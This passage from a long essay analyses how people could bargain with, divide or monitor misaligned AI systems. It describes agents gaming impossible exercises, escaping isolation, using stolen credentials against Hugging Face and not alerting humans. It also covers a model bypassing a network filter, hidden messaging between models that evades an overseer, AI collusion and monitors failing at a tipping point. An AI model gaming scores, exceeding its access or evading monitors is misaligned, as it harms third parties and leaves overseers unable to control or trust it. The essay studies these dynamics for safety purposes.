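| Claude Sonnet 5 | About 10% | About 24% |

This is far from what Thornley and MacAskill want. At $10 million, an AI with α = 0.01 would value the gamble at barely more than its worst outcome, almost 50% below its average. The α that fits Opus 5's choices falls from about 0.04 at $10 to about 0.00000013 at $10 million. Nothing in this pattern suggests a limit on the guaranteed amount the model would require in place of a gamble. An AI that valued an even chance of controlling the universe at 15% below its average would still require a guaranteed 42.5% of the universe to give up that chance.

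Opus 5 was more cautious in realistic scenarios, especially those about its own position. In one, it could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take an even chance of making 80 or 10. It chose the 14, explaining that it didn't value independence for its own sake and that oversight would catch its mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash turned down a guaranteed 34 for the same gamble, because its average was 45.

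Opus 5's answer is reassuring, but it sounds more like acceptance of oversight than dislike of risk. A misaligned AI might not accept oversight, or might only claim to. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 is harder to assess because it refused many of the questions, including all of those in some sets about its own tokens.

All these gambles were hypothetical and had even odds. People are often more cautious when the money is real, and a model's stated choices may not match what it does as an agent. Mikaelson and colleagues also point out that a model may be copying what it expects a user to prefer. If so, we could learn little from these choices about how a misaligned AI would choose for itself.

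### Deals with early misaligned AI systems

Deals are most promising while an AI is capable enough to be useful or dangerous but not confident that it could win. *Making deals with early schemers* (Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) examines this period, and Forethought builds on it. An extremely powerful AI might be almost certain of victory, but a weaker one, possibly the same AI earlier in its training, will probably exist first. The weaker AI would have to consider that an apparent chance to escape might be a test, or that it might be monitored. These doubts lower its estimate of p before any fighting starts.

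A deal could cover more than good behaviour. Forethought's list of tasks, which draws on Lukas Finnveden's 2025 writing on cooperation with misaligned AI systems, includes safety research, finding security flaws, and exposing other misaligned systems. Some tasks would weaken the AI's own position. If solving a problem in AI safety would cut the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%, a risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe in return, while one with α = 0.01 would need only $1.99.

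Resisters might be able to use the same idea during a conflict. An AI that wouldn't surrender might still sell them a small part of its advantage, such as the location of one weapons store. They could check each purchase before making the next, but the AI would have to trust them to let it keep and use the money.

Some work is hard to check, and a misaligned AI could hand over flawed safety research that looked sound. Developers could promise to pay once they were able to judge the research. If that took five years and the AI discounted the future by 10% a year, the original payment of $394 would have to rise to about $633. The AI would also have to believe that the developers would still pay after its research had helped them build a replacement.

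### Making the offer believable

According to Forethought, the most important way to earn an AI's trust is to pay it, both during training and afterwards. The required sums are small, so developers could build a long record of keeping their promises and the AI would know they had little to gain by cheating it, neither of which would be true if they promised it half the universe.

Developers have a serious credibility problem because they control almost everything an AI sees. They could invent a payment record, and researchers already have reasons to make fake offers as tests. If an AI can't tell real offers from fake ones, each fake offer it learns about also lowers q for the real ones.

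Thornley and MacAskill, drawing partly on Finnveden's work, suggest several remedies. Companies could adopt honesty policies and reserve a communication channel in which nobody ever makes a fake offer. They could appoint teams to negotiate with AI systems and pay the systems, and put evidence of their commitments on the internet and in public records that would be hard to forge. A charitable trust could have a legal duty to fulfil AI systems' reasonable requests. Giving AI systems legal rights would go further.

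Trust would also affect who else could buy the AI's help. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that its developer will pay it $394, and at most a 50% chance that a rival will pay, it turns the rival down however much the rival offers. But if it trusted the rival more, a modest bribe could be enough to turn it against its developer. Resisters might likewise win over an AI that no longer believed the company running it.

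That trust would be much harder to keep through a war. A long record of paying wages to AI systems that cooperate doesn't show that people would pay one that had just attacked them. An independent trustee might help if it held the money before the conflict and neither side could seize it, but this would do little good if people deleted the AI before it could spend anything.

Paying the AI in advance would avoid part of this problem. Suppose the AI already has savings that it would lose in a failed rebellion, and is certain it can keep and use them if it cooperates. With α = 0.01, savings of $231 would be enough to make it cooperate even if it had a 90% chance of winning. But if people froze the AI's account as soon as they suspected it, the AI would again have nothing to lose.

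## Disagreement among AI systems

Portugal's elite split over whether its African colonies were worth fighting for, even though it had no voters to fear. If a takeover involved several AI systems, they could split too. Resisters might then need to win over only some of them to make the rest fail.

### Copies, rivals and factions

Copies of one model are the least likely to disagree about goals, because they share the same weights, but their interests can still conflict. If a model wants as many paperclips as possible and doesn't care who makes them, all its copies want the same thing. But if each copy wants its own paperclips, or a high score on its own task, what helps one copy can hurt another.

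Different models, perhaps from different companies, may have entirely different goals. They could still attack together, but they would have to divide whatever they won.

AI systems with the same goal can also split into factions over how to pursue it. Suppose some want to attack people now and others want to wait. The attack has a 90% chance of success if they all wait, a 70% chance if they all attack now, and a 20% chance if half of them attack alone. Once the impatient half has started, the patient half does better by joining in. The dispute would lead to an early attack, which is better for people because it is less likely to succeed, but neither faction would give up on attacking. Mack's settler regimes also argued about how to fight the insurgents but never about whether to fight them.

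*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines miscoordination as agents with the same goal failing to work together, conflict as agents with different goals failing to work together, and collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Resisters would hope for miscoordination or conflict and fear collusion.

### What two AI systems might do

Suppose two equally strong AI systems with different goals both want control of everything people now have, a prize worth 100. They could unite against people and split the prize evenly. If their joint chance of winning is 90%, each has an expected gain of 45.

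The two AI systems could instead fight each other first, while people stay out of it. Suppose each system is equally likely to win, the fight destroys a fifth of a prize worth 100, and the weakened survivor has a 60% chance of beating people afterwards. Each system can then expect only 0.5 × 0.6 × 80 = 24.

People would have a 40% chance against the survivor, compared with 10% against the two systems together. But they would first have to live through a war between AI systems that might not care whether people survived. Either system might destroy a power station because its rival was using it, even if a city also relied on it, or seize people's factories to keep them from the other side.

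The remaining possibility is that one system sides with people. It would be a valuable ally because it could understand the other system's plans and perhaps match its abilities. But it would still be misaligned, and after a joint victory it might be the strongest party left.

With these numbers, two systems that trusted each other would unite, unless people offered one of them something better than 45.

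### What would help them unite

The bargaining model that Goldstein applied to people and AI systems works equally well for two AI systems, so some division of the prize would leave both better off than fighting.

Differences between AI systems' goals can make a deal between them easier. If one system mainly needs energy and the other mainly needs metals, each can have most of what it needs. If both need the same things, they could train a successor together and give it a mixture of their goals. This would remove the risk of one system growing stronger and breaking the agreement, as long as both could check what they had built.

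Similar systems might also cooperate because each expects the other to reason as it does. Suppose two copies of a model each choose whether to stay loyal to the other or betray it. Each gets 3 if both stay loyal and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Let r be the chance that the two make the same choice. A copy that treats its own choice as evidence about the other's calculates an expected payoff of 3r from loyalty and r + 5(1 − r) from betrayal. Loyalty is better when r is above 5/7, or about 71%.

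Hammond and colleagues describe this as evidential reasoning, and decision theorists disagree about whether it is sound. The usual objection is that one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, so betrayal gives a copy a better outcome whatever the other does. Shared weights would therefore help most if the model accepted this reasoning and its copies were in similar enough situations to keep r high. Two instances that had spent months on different work might be in situations too different for that.

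Communication helps too, and people may be unable to monitor it. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Motwani and colleagues asked language models to pass messages hidden in ordinary-looking text while another model watched. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and the older GPT-3.5 18%. Success rates rose significantly when the two communicating models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. Both models are now very old, and copies of a single model share much of their background knowledge.

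Some AI systems may be able to coordinate without exchanging messages. When German petrol stations began using software that adjusted prices automatically, profit margins rose by 28% in places with two competing stations. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the programs had learned to keep prices high together. The programs could learn that colluding was profitable without being told to collude. But pricing petrol is much simpler than planning a takeover, and the programs could learn over many rounds of pricing.

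### What would keep them apart

Private information can block a deal between two AI systems, just as it can between an AI and people. Suppose they have to divide a prize worth 100, and a fight would destroy a fifth of it. System A doesn't know whether system B is strong, with a 75% chance of winning, or weak, with a 25% chance. A strong B expects 60 from a fight and will refuse anything less, while a weak B will accept 20.

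Suppose A thinks there is a 70% chance that B is weak. A could demand 40, which B would accept either way, or 80, which B would accept only if it was weak. If B was strong, they would fight and A could expect 20. Demanding 80 would therefore get A 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62 on average, so A demands 80 and accepts a 30% chance of a fight. A would do the same whenever it thought the chance that B was weak was more than one third.

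B can't solve this by announcing that it is strong, because a weak system would announce the same thing. Hammond and colleagues point out that more capable AI won't automatically fix the problem, since it comes from the systems' incentives and not from a lack of skill. However, AI systems might be able to prove things to each other that people can't, for example by letting another system inspect the code they run on.

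Another danger is that each system commits itself to a demand the other can't accept. Anthony DiGiovanni examines this in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems. In his model, each system can bind itself in advance to a rule for bargaining, such as never accepting less than half. The systems then learn each other's rules and bargain. If one has locked in a demand for 50% and the other a demand for 70%, they can't both get what they want. Each then does whatever it had planned to do if bargaining failed, which might be to walk away or to fight.

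Conditional rules can avoid some of these failures. A system could demand everything if it can prove that the other would give in, and otherwise accept half. Two systems following this rule could settle on half each. They could also agree in advance on what to do if their demands clashed. If they demanded 50 and 70 out of 100, they might shrink both demands in proportion and take about 42 and 58. Each would do better than the 40 it could expect from an even fight that destroyed a fifth of the prize. But proportional shrinking would tempt both to start with larger demands.

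A system may also gain by committing early to a large demand, because the other system must then choose between giving in and fighting. The other system may respond by refusing to learn what its opponent has committed to, so that the commitment can't influence it. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky because both systems might refuse. He doesn't assume that the systems will predict each other's commitments correctly, so even very capable systems could end up in a fight that neither wanted.

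DiGiovanni's model leaves out private information and assumes that every commitment is believable. Real AI systems would face uncertainty about each other's strength as well as clashing demands.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems can fail to cooperate even when all of them would benefit. Piatti and colleagues (2024, summarised in Hammond and colleagues) gave groups of language models a shared resource, such as a lake full of fish. Even with the best model, the resource survived only 54% of the time. Otherwise the agents used it up, although they would all have ended up with more if they had taken less. Current models may do much better.

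Resisters could try to make these problems worse by cutting links between AI systems or by giving them reasons to distrust each other. Spreading lies would be a poor way to do this, because people would also need the systems to believe their offers. If the effort succeeded too well, people might be caught in a war between AI systems.

### What an informer would want

An informer is a system that reveals a planned attack to people in return for a reward. For the two systems that each expect 45% of the prize from a joint attack, we assume that both are risk-neutral, that informing makes the attack fail, and that neither expects the other to inform.

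The informer has to expect more than 45% of the prize from people. If it is certain they will keep their promise, an offer slightly above 45% is enough. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance they will, they have to promise more than 90%. If it puts the chance at 45% or less, even a promise of the whole prize wouldn't be enough.

This is an enormous amount to offer, but it is half of what a single AI with the same chance of winning would want. The amount falls further as the number of partners rises. Ten equal systems would each expect 9% of the prize, so people could win over the first informer by offering slightly more than that.

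People have to promise the informer more if informing doesn't stop the attack. Suppose the other system attacks anyway and still has a 40% chance of winning. People can reward the informer only if they win, which happens 60% of the time. Even if they are certain to keep their word, they have to promise it more than 75% of the prize.

Loyalty is also worth more if the partners' goals overlap. If the informer values its partner's share at 40% of its own, loyalty is worth 45 + 0.4 × 45 = 63. For two copies that don't care which of them wins, loyalty is worth the full 90, so people would have to offer as much as they would to an AI with no partner. Such a copy would inform for a small reward only if it thought the attack was likely to fail anyway.

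A system will inform for a smaller reward if it suspects that its partner will inform first. If it puts the chance of that at 40%, loyalty is worth only 0.6 × 45 = 27. Competition authorities use this kind of fear when they offer immunity to the first cartel member to confess. Resisters could do the same by promising a large reward to the first informer and little or nothing to later ones.

Risk aversion has a much larger effect on the reward needed. An AI with the utility function that Forethought recommends, with α = 0.01, loses practically nothing by sharing the prize, so loyalty is worth 0.9 to it, the same as if it had no partner. The table compares the smallest reward that would persuade this AI with the smallest that would persuade a risk-neutral one.

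| Informer's trust that people will pay | Risk-neutral AI | Risk-averse AI (α = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 45.5% of the prize | $240 |
| 95% | 47.4% of the prize | $295 |
| 51% | 88.2% of the prize | No reward works |
| 40% | No reward works | No reward works |

Risk aversion makes an AI system willing to inform for a very small reward if it trusts people almost completely. With only moderate trust, no reward is large enough to persuade the risk-averse system, while the risk-neutral one can still be paid to inform. Suspicion between the partners can change this. If the risk-averse system thinks there is a 50% chance that its partner will inform first, loyalty is worth only 0.45, and a reward of $215 is enough even with 51% trust.

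People would need to check what an informer told them before they paid. A system could try to get rid of a rival by inventing a plot, or hide a serious plot by revealing a minor one. Paying a dishonest informer $295 would do little harm, but a reward of nearly half of everything could give a misaligned AI the means for its own takeover.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents worked together in ways that their developer, OpenAI, had not authorised. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and meant to keep them isolated, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they did next. METR is a non-profit that tests how well AI systems can act on their own. Two of its staff and a researcher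 from Redwood Research carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices.

About 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of them had exercises that were impossible to complete, but they still wanted a passing score. This led about 700 agents to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They mainly hoped to learn how OpenAI scored the exercises.

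Around 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased research model, and the others appear to have been copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident is therefore mostly evidence about how copies of the same model behave.

The agents organised themselves quickly. One of them sent out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Agents asked others to hold off while they worked on something, and let other agents veto risky plans. In one case, an agent needed to act while the agent responsible for the task was silent, so it announced a countdown, received no objection and went ahead. The responsible agent later thanked it. Another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before acting on its own proposal.

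The agents still had some problems trusting each other, even though they were copies. One agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered a response it hadn't intended. Some agents then began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages so others could check who sent them. An agent that had asked everyone to wait found that someone had since altered shared work, and it suspected a reckless or malicious agent.

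METR saw several agents give up their own chances for the group by crashing or ending their own runs in experiments that gave the others useful information. Other agents recruited volunteers for these experiments, sometimes with heavy pressure. The volunteers often believed they had already failed their own exercises and so had little to lose. One agent that still had plenty of computing budget hesitated, then agreed because its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". Another cancelled its experiment shortly before finishing because it thought the risk to its own score was too high.

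Shared interest seems to explain more of this cooperation than loyalty does. Investigators used AI to help label the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. They labeled 97 agents as wanting information about the scoring or access to it, and 21 as wanting to help other agents or the group. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check the labels closely.

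Also, one agent's passing score apparently took nothing away from another's, so each could share what it learned without losing anything. AI systems that had to split control of the world might cooperate less easily.

### How few agents objected

At least one agent declined to take part in the attack because it recognised another agent's work as malicious. A second agent kept using stolen access but held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board for consent to email the owner of a dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access, and the third agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed it had the same name as the one that had found the stolen Hugging Face credentials, so the veto was hardly a sign of opposition to the attack.

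METR looked at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, and more than 90% of them joined in. Some of the other agents may have stopped running before the attack began, so the difference between 1,200 and 700 doesn't mean that 500 agents refused to join.

None of the agents alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered doing so. One decided it wasn't its task to report exposed credentials. Others thought they had no way to reach a person and didn't look for one. Some agents raised their concerns with the message board instead, treating it as a reasonable authority.

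Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their instructions, but this rarely stopped them. One concluded that it should continue because it thought its task was impossible and saw "peers doing it". This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that an AI system's scruples will lead it to expose a plot. But nobody had offered these agents a reward for informing or given them an obvious way to do it, so the incident didn't test whether they would inform if they had both. Developers could provide both fairly easily and see whether more agents came forward.

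The investigators were limited to six days at OpenAI, about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. They couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes this. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents, which might explain much of what happened.

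The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Since GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, METR couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. The counts of motives and of agents that considered alerting people depend on this analysis.

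### Competition for human help

Rivalry between AI systems could also help people in peacetime, if the systems compete for human workers. Mohseni calculated how much people could gain from this competition when the systems don't care about them.

Suppose two AI systems want to work with people, and people can work with only one of them. The system that gets their help can produce 1, and the system that doesn't can produce θ. A system that offers people a share x keeps 1 − x if it wins. It will raise its offer as long as 1 − x is greater than θ, because winning is still better than losing. The bidding therefore stops at

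x = 1 − θ.

Competition among AI systems can increase the share people receive, but only up to the value of their help to those systems. A single uncaring AI would give up at most the same amount if people could do it no damage. Adding more competitors doesn't raise this limit, because competition doesn't make human help more useful. Once the systems don't need people at all, the limit is zero.

Competition could still make a large difference below the limit. In many of the cases Mohseni solved, people missed out on a good bargain only because the AI had too much bargaining power. If AI systems had bid against each other up to the limit, people would have gotten a good bargain wherever one was possible.

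But the bidders have to be genuine rivals. Mohseni notes that copies of one model, or several systems run by one developer, may bargain as a single party. Ten thousand copies that agreed not to outbid one another would give people no more leverage than one AI.

### A friendly AI may lose ground

An AI system might side with people because it cares about them, in which case they wouldn't have to offer it anything in return. It could still lose influence to systems that cared less. Suppose two systems start with equal resources. One keeps everything it produces and doubles its resources every year. The other gives some of its output to people and grows by 80% a year. After ten years, the second system holds about 26% of their combined resources.

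Mohseni proves a more general version of this result. If AI systems grow in proportion to what they keep, and at least one system with resources cares too little about people, the human share eventually falls to or below the level that leaves people no better off than before AI, even if another system is well aligned.

The systems in this model decide what to give in each period without planning ahead. A caring AI that did plan ahead might keep its resources until it had defeated or outgrown its rivals, and give to people afterwards. People would have to trust it for a long time while it behaved much like an AI that didn't care about them.

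### AI systems that police one another

People could stop the less caring systems from spreading by catching and penalising them. In Mohseni's model, an aligned variant of an AI leaves people a share of its resources, while a misaligned variant leaves them nothing. Whichever variant keeps more resources spreads faster. A penalty could be anything that reduces the misaligned variant's resources, such as developers retiring it or customers leaving it.

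Suppose the aligned variant leaves people 0.1 of its resources and keeps 0.9. Monitors have an 80% chance of detecting a misaligned variant, and detection removes half of its resources. The misaligned variant loses 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 on average and keeps 0.6, which is less than the aligned variant's 0.9, so it dies out.

The result can change if the monitors are AI systems from the same population. In the model, only aligned monitors report misaligned variants, so the chance of detection falls as misaligned variants spread.

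| Misaligned share of the population | Chance of detection | Misaligned variant keeps | Aligned variant keeps | Misaligned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.90 | Falls |
| 50% | 40% | 0.80 | 0.90 | Falls |
| 75% | 20% | 0.90 | 0.90 | Stays the same |
| 90% | 8% | 0.96 | 0.90 | Rises |

The tipping point is 75%. Below it, misaligned variants die out. Above it, they take over, because too few monitors are left to catch them. The general formula is

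tipping point = 1 − (share left to people) / (fraction removed × initial chance of detection).

With these numbers, that is 1 − 0.1/(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.75.

The 75% tipping point falls quickly if detection gets harder. If the initial chance of detection is 30% instead of 80%, the tipping point is about 33%. If the chance is 20%, the tipping point is zero, and even a few misaligned variants can spread through the whole population. More generous aligned systems are also easier to replace. If they leave people 0.3 instead of 0.1, the tipping point drops from 75% to 25%.

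The formula assumes that misaligned systems never report each other, but a system with different goals might expose a competitor, which would make detection easier. It also assumes that aligned monitors do their job. The agents on the July message board weren't monitors, but their silence suggests that developers shouldn't expect AI systems to report one another unless that is part of their task.

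Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population of AI systems they watch. People are the obvious choice, but they may find it hard to monitor AI systems without AI help. METR considered GPT-5.6 Sol an unreliable analyst with a possible motive to mislead, but still concluded that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI assistance.

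## Dependence on human firms and governments

People can watch AI systems from outside because people still run the machines those systems depend on. Human workers operate the power stations, chip factories and data centres, and companies run by humans pay for them. The last candidate for the part of political will is the AI's dependence on these people, some of whom could stop working or paying.

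An AI depends on people materially if it needs their labour to make chips, generate power and repair machines. It depends on them politically if it acts through a host, such as a company or government, that could switch it off. The host can have political will in Mack's sense, because a company has investors, customers and staff, a government has voters, and courts can give orders to both. Resisters might therefore wear down the host's will even if nothing could wear down the AI.

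### How long an AI would need human labour

At the start of 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra proposed a milestone she called self-sufficient AI in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. A population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

The systems would need robots to maintain their power supply and data centers just to keep running. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power plants. This is still less demanding than full independence (θ = 1), because an AI could survive and grow while producing much less than it did with human help.

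In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it could happen within five years, and more likely than not will within ten. Lee puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens. They disagree mostly about robots.

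Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are limited mainly by the AI that controls them. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind. Their hands can't match human hands, and a robot that needs repairs after a few days can't replace a person who works for decades. He expects that producing 100 million or a billion affordable, reliable robots will take 10 to 20 years after someone builds a prototype with all the necessary abilities.

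The date by which factories will have built enough humanoid robots depends heavily on when production starts doubling steadily. Suppose factories make 10,000 robots this year and double production every year. They will have built a million after about 7 years, 100 million after about 13 and a billion after about 17, so needing a thousand times as many robots adds only ten years. The number of working robots also depends on how long each one lasts. If every robot broke beyond repair after a week, factories making 10,000 a year would keep only about 190 working at any time.

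Lee also points to tacit knowledge, skills that workers have but nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that very capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. She also considers a route without ordinary robots, in which a superintelligence directs laboratory work to create tiny self-copying machines.

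In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, asked how quickly machines could replace human labour once AI could do all human cognitive work at a competitive cost. Using 2017 US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another, Binder estimated that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year without new technology, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

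Getting to that point would take longer, because the automated factories don't exist yet. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Binder doesn't predict when AI will reach the starting point and says nobody knows whether it will be 2030 or 2050.

Binder's calculation partly addresses Lee's objections. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive barely changes the growth rate, and making robots wear out ten times as fast would have a broadly similar effect. But Binder assumes that AI can do every physical job, including repairs, which is what Lee mainly doubts. These forecasts rest on judgement as well as data, and their range, from 5 years to never, is too wide for resisters to plan around a particular date.

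### How many people an AI would need

An AI could become much harder to resist well before it was self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agrees. Nobody has counted carefully, and Cotra would like someone to do so and track how the number changes.

The number of people needed could fall sharply while some human work remained essential. Cotra describes unskilled workers wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything affordably, but he expects it to take tens of millions of people, because the remaining jobs would be scattered among mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces around the world. Cotra thinks thousands might be enough.

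If she is right, an AI could get the workers it needs by threatening a small group or finding willing defectors. As Planned Obsolescence points out, it could also take over the world and keep control while people still did key physical jobs for it. An AI's material dependence on people gives them leverage only if they can refuse to cooperate.

Suppose machines do 95% of the tasks, but nothing runs without the 5% that people do. If everyone refused to do those tasks, output would collapse, so θ would be close to zero.

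But automation would leave many people free to do that one task. In an economy that once employed 100 million people and has not grown, the remaining work might employ 5 million. There would be 19 possible replacements for every worker who went on strike, although some would need training.

### Why a replaceable supplier has no leverage

Mohseni proves a general version of this point. If an AI can buy something it needs from any of several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs what they supply.

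Suppose an AI would lose 40 units of output if nobody maintained its cooling systems, and three towns could do the work. Each town had 10 units before AI existed. A town that gets no deal now has only 5, because the AI has outbid it for land and energy. One town offers to do the work if it ends up with 20, a second offers to accept 15, and the third 10. The bidding continues until the winning town ends up with just over 5. It is worse off than before AI, even though its work is worth 40 to the AI.

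If the three towns bargained together, they could threaten the AI with the full loss of 40. They would then be a chokepoint, meaning a supplier or group of suppliers that the AI can't replace. All three would have to stay in the coalition, though a town could gain by leaving and taking the contract for itself.

Chip making may be the best real example. Cotra describes TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, as the bottleneck in making AI chips, and Lee says that thousands of people in Taiwan know how to handle particular problems with its machines. They would be hard to replace quickly. But installed chips would keep working during a strike, so a strike would slow the AI's growth before it much reduced its current output. Power workers could cut that output immediately, but they would probably be easier to replace.

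Control over a chokepoint also benefits only the people who have it. In an example Mohseni computed, a small elite controls the AI's computing and supply chain. The elite stays better off than before AI until the AI is almost independent, even if the AI doesn't care about people at all. To stay better off too, the rest of the population needs the AI to care a great deal about people, and needs this long before the AI is almost independent. Resisters might therefore find that the people with leverage are doing well and don't want to use it.

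### The host as a chokepoint

An AI's host may be harder to replace than any group of workers. Suppose an AI produces 100 units of output on its host's computers. A threat to switch it off would put all 100 at risk if its weights couldn't leave, but only 10 if it could move them to another company and produce 90 there. Preventing an AI from copying itself elsewhere therefore preserves the host's leverage.

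Salib and Goldstein pointed out that the law leaves decisions about an AI to the company that owns it. People resisting the AI might therefore need to persuade only a few executives, or a court or government that could overrule them.

Switching off an AI differs from making it concede, because the AI loses the means to carry on but might still want to as much as ever. In the stopping condition, a host that shuts the AI down lowers p, the AI's chance of winning. If the AI can't prevent the shutdown, it doesn't matter how patient it is or how little it cares about losses.

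### The pauses of 2026

Hosts used this power in 2026, though none of them was fighting a takeover. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had "critical" cyber capabilities, meaning that it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

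OpenAI went further on 18 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two main reasons: the July attack by the company's agents on Hugging Face, and the test results for Astra, which had played no part in that attack.

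A second pause followed in September. On the 20th, an internal model trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog got past a weak network filter and consulted an outside chatbot without permission. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its models on 1 October, after 11 days. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* instead linked the pause to agents probing government sites, and counted it as the company's second in three months.

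OpenAI didn't simply return to its earlier practices. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company was still pacing development and had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

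Anthropic also paused some training and cyber evaluations in 2026. It later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. It said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported, citing TechCrunch.

Over 1,100 employees of AI companies called for tools to pace development, while President Trump refused to slow it. The companies therefore slowed down without the US president forcing them to.

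### What moved the companies

The clearest rule behind the August decisions came from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company wrote and can change. The framework requires safeguards during the development of a model that reaches the critical level, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. An internal group recommends which safeguards to use, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

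Outside pressure probably contributed. The July attack hit another company, Hugging Face, so OpenAI couldn't treat it as a private mistake, and more incidents like it could have driven away customers or led to lawsuits. The public record doesn't show how much this mattered. A company's stated reasons are weak evidence, because it has little to gain by announcing that pressure works on it.

Staff can influence a host without striking. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies become much more interested in a practice after a few recruits do this. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but suspects that some candidates might praise a practice to seem a good fit for the job.

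OpenAI's agreements with independent evaluators show the weakness of voluntary commitments. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's promise to give such evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the agreements because OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but judged that the access fell short of Altman's pledge.

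OpenAI said the agreements met its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between leading technology companies and the US government. It didn't mention the stronger pledge. Resisters who rely on a host's promises need some way to penalize the host if it breaks them.

The immediate cause of the pauses seems to have been the firms' own judgement, prompted by serious incidents and test results. This is encouraging in that a firm can act quickly. OpenAI's September pause began on the day of the incident that Exame describes, whereas France took years to leave Algeria.

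But political will was easy to muster in these cases, because the companies had evidence that something was wrong, still controlled their systems, and expected to resume soon. Exame notes that OpenAI itself judged its safeguards good enough to restart.

### Why hosts keep going

A pause costs the host money and may help its rivals. OpenAI said its pause hurt it competitively, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. Amodei similarly says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

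Suppose a company thinks there is a 2% chance that its model will cause a disaster that would cost the company 1,000. Its expected loss is 20. If a pause would remove the risk and cost only 12 in lost business, the company should pause. But if it expects a rival to continue, leaving a 1% chance of the same disaster, pausing saves only 10, so the company does better by carrying on.

Resisters could change this calculation without doing anything to the AI. If lawsuits or angry customers doubled what the disaster would cost the company, a pause that only halved the risk would still save it 20, so it would pause again. Laws that made the rival pause too would have the same effect.

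OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for governments to shift companies' incentives and to help them monitor and coordinate with one another. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later proposed shared safety standards that would limit how far AI could exceed human abilities, at least until safety methods improved. According to InfoCom, the company argues that common standards would keep careful firms from falling behind, but it does not say how anyone would enforce the limits.

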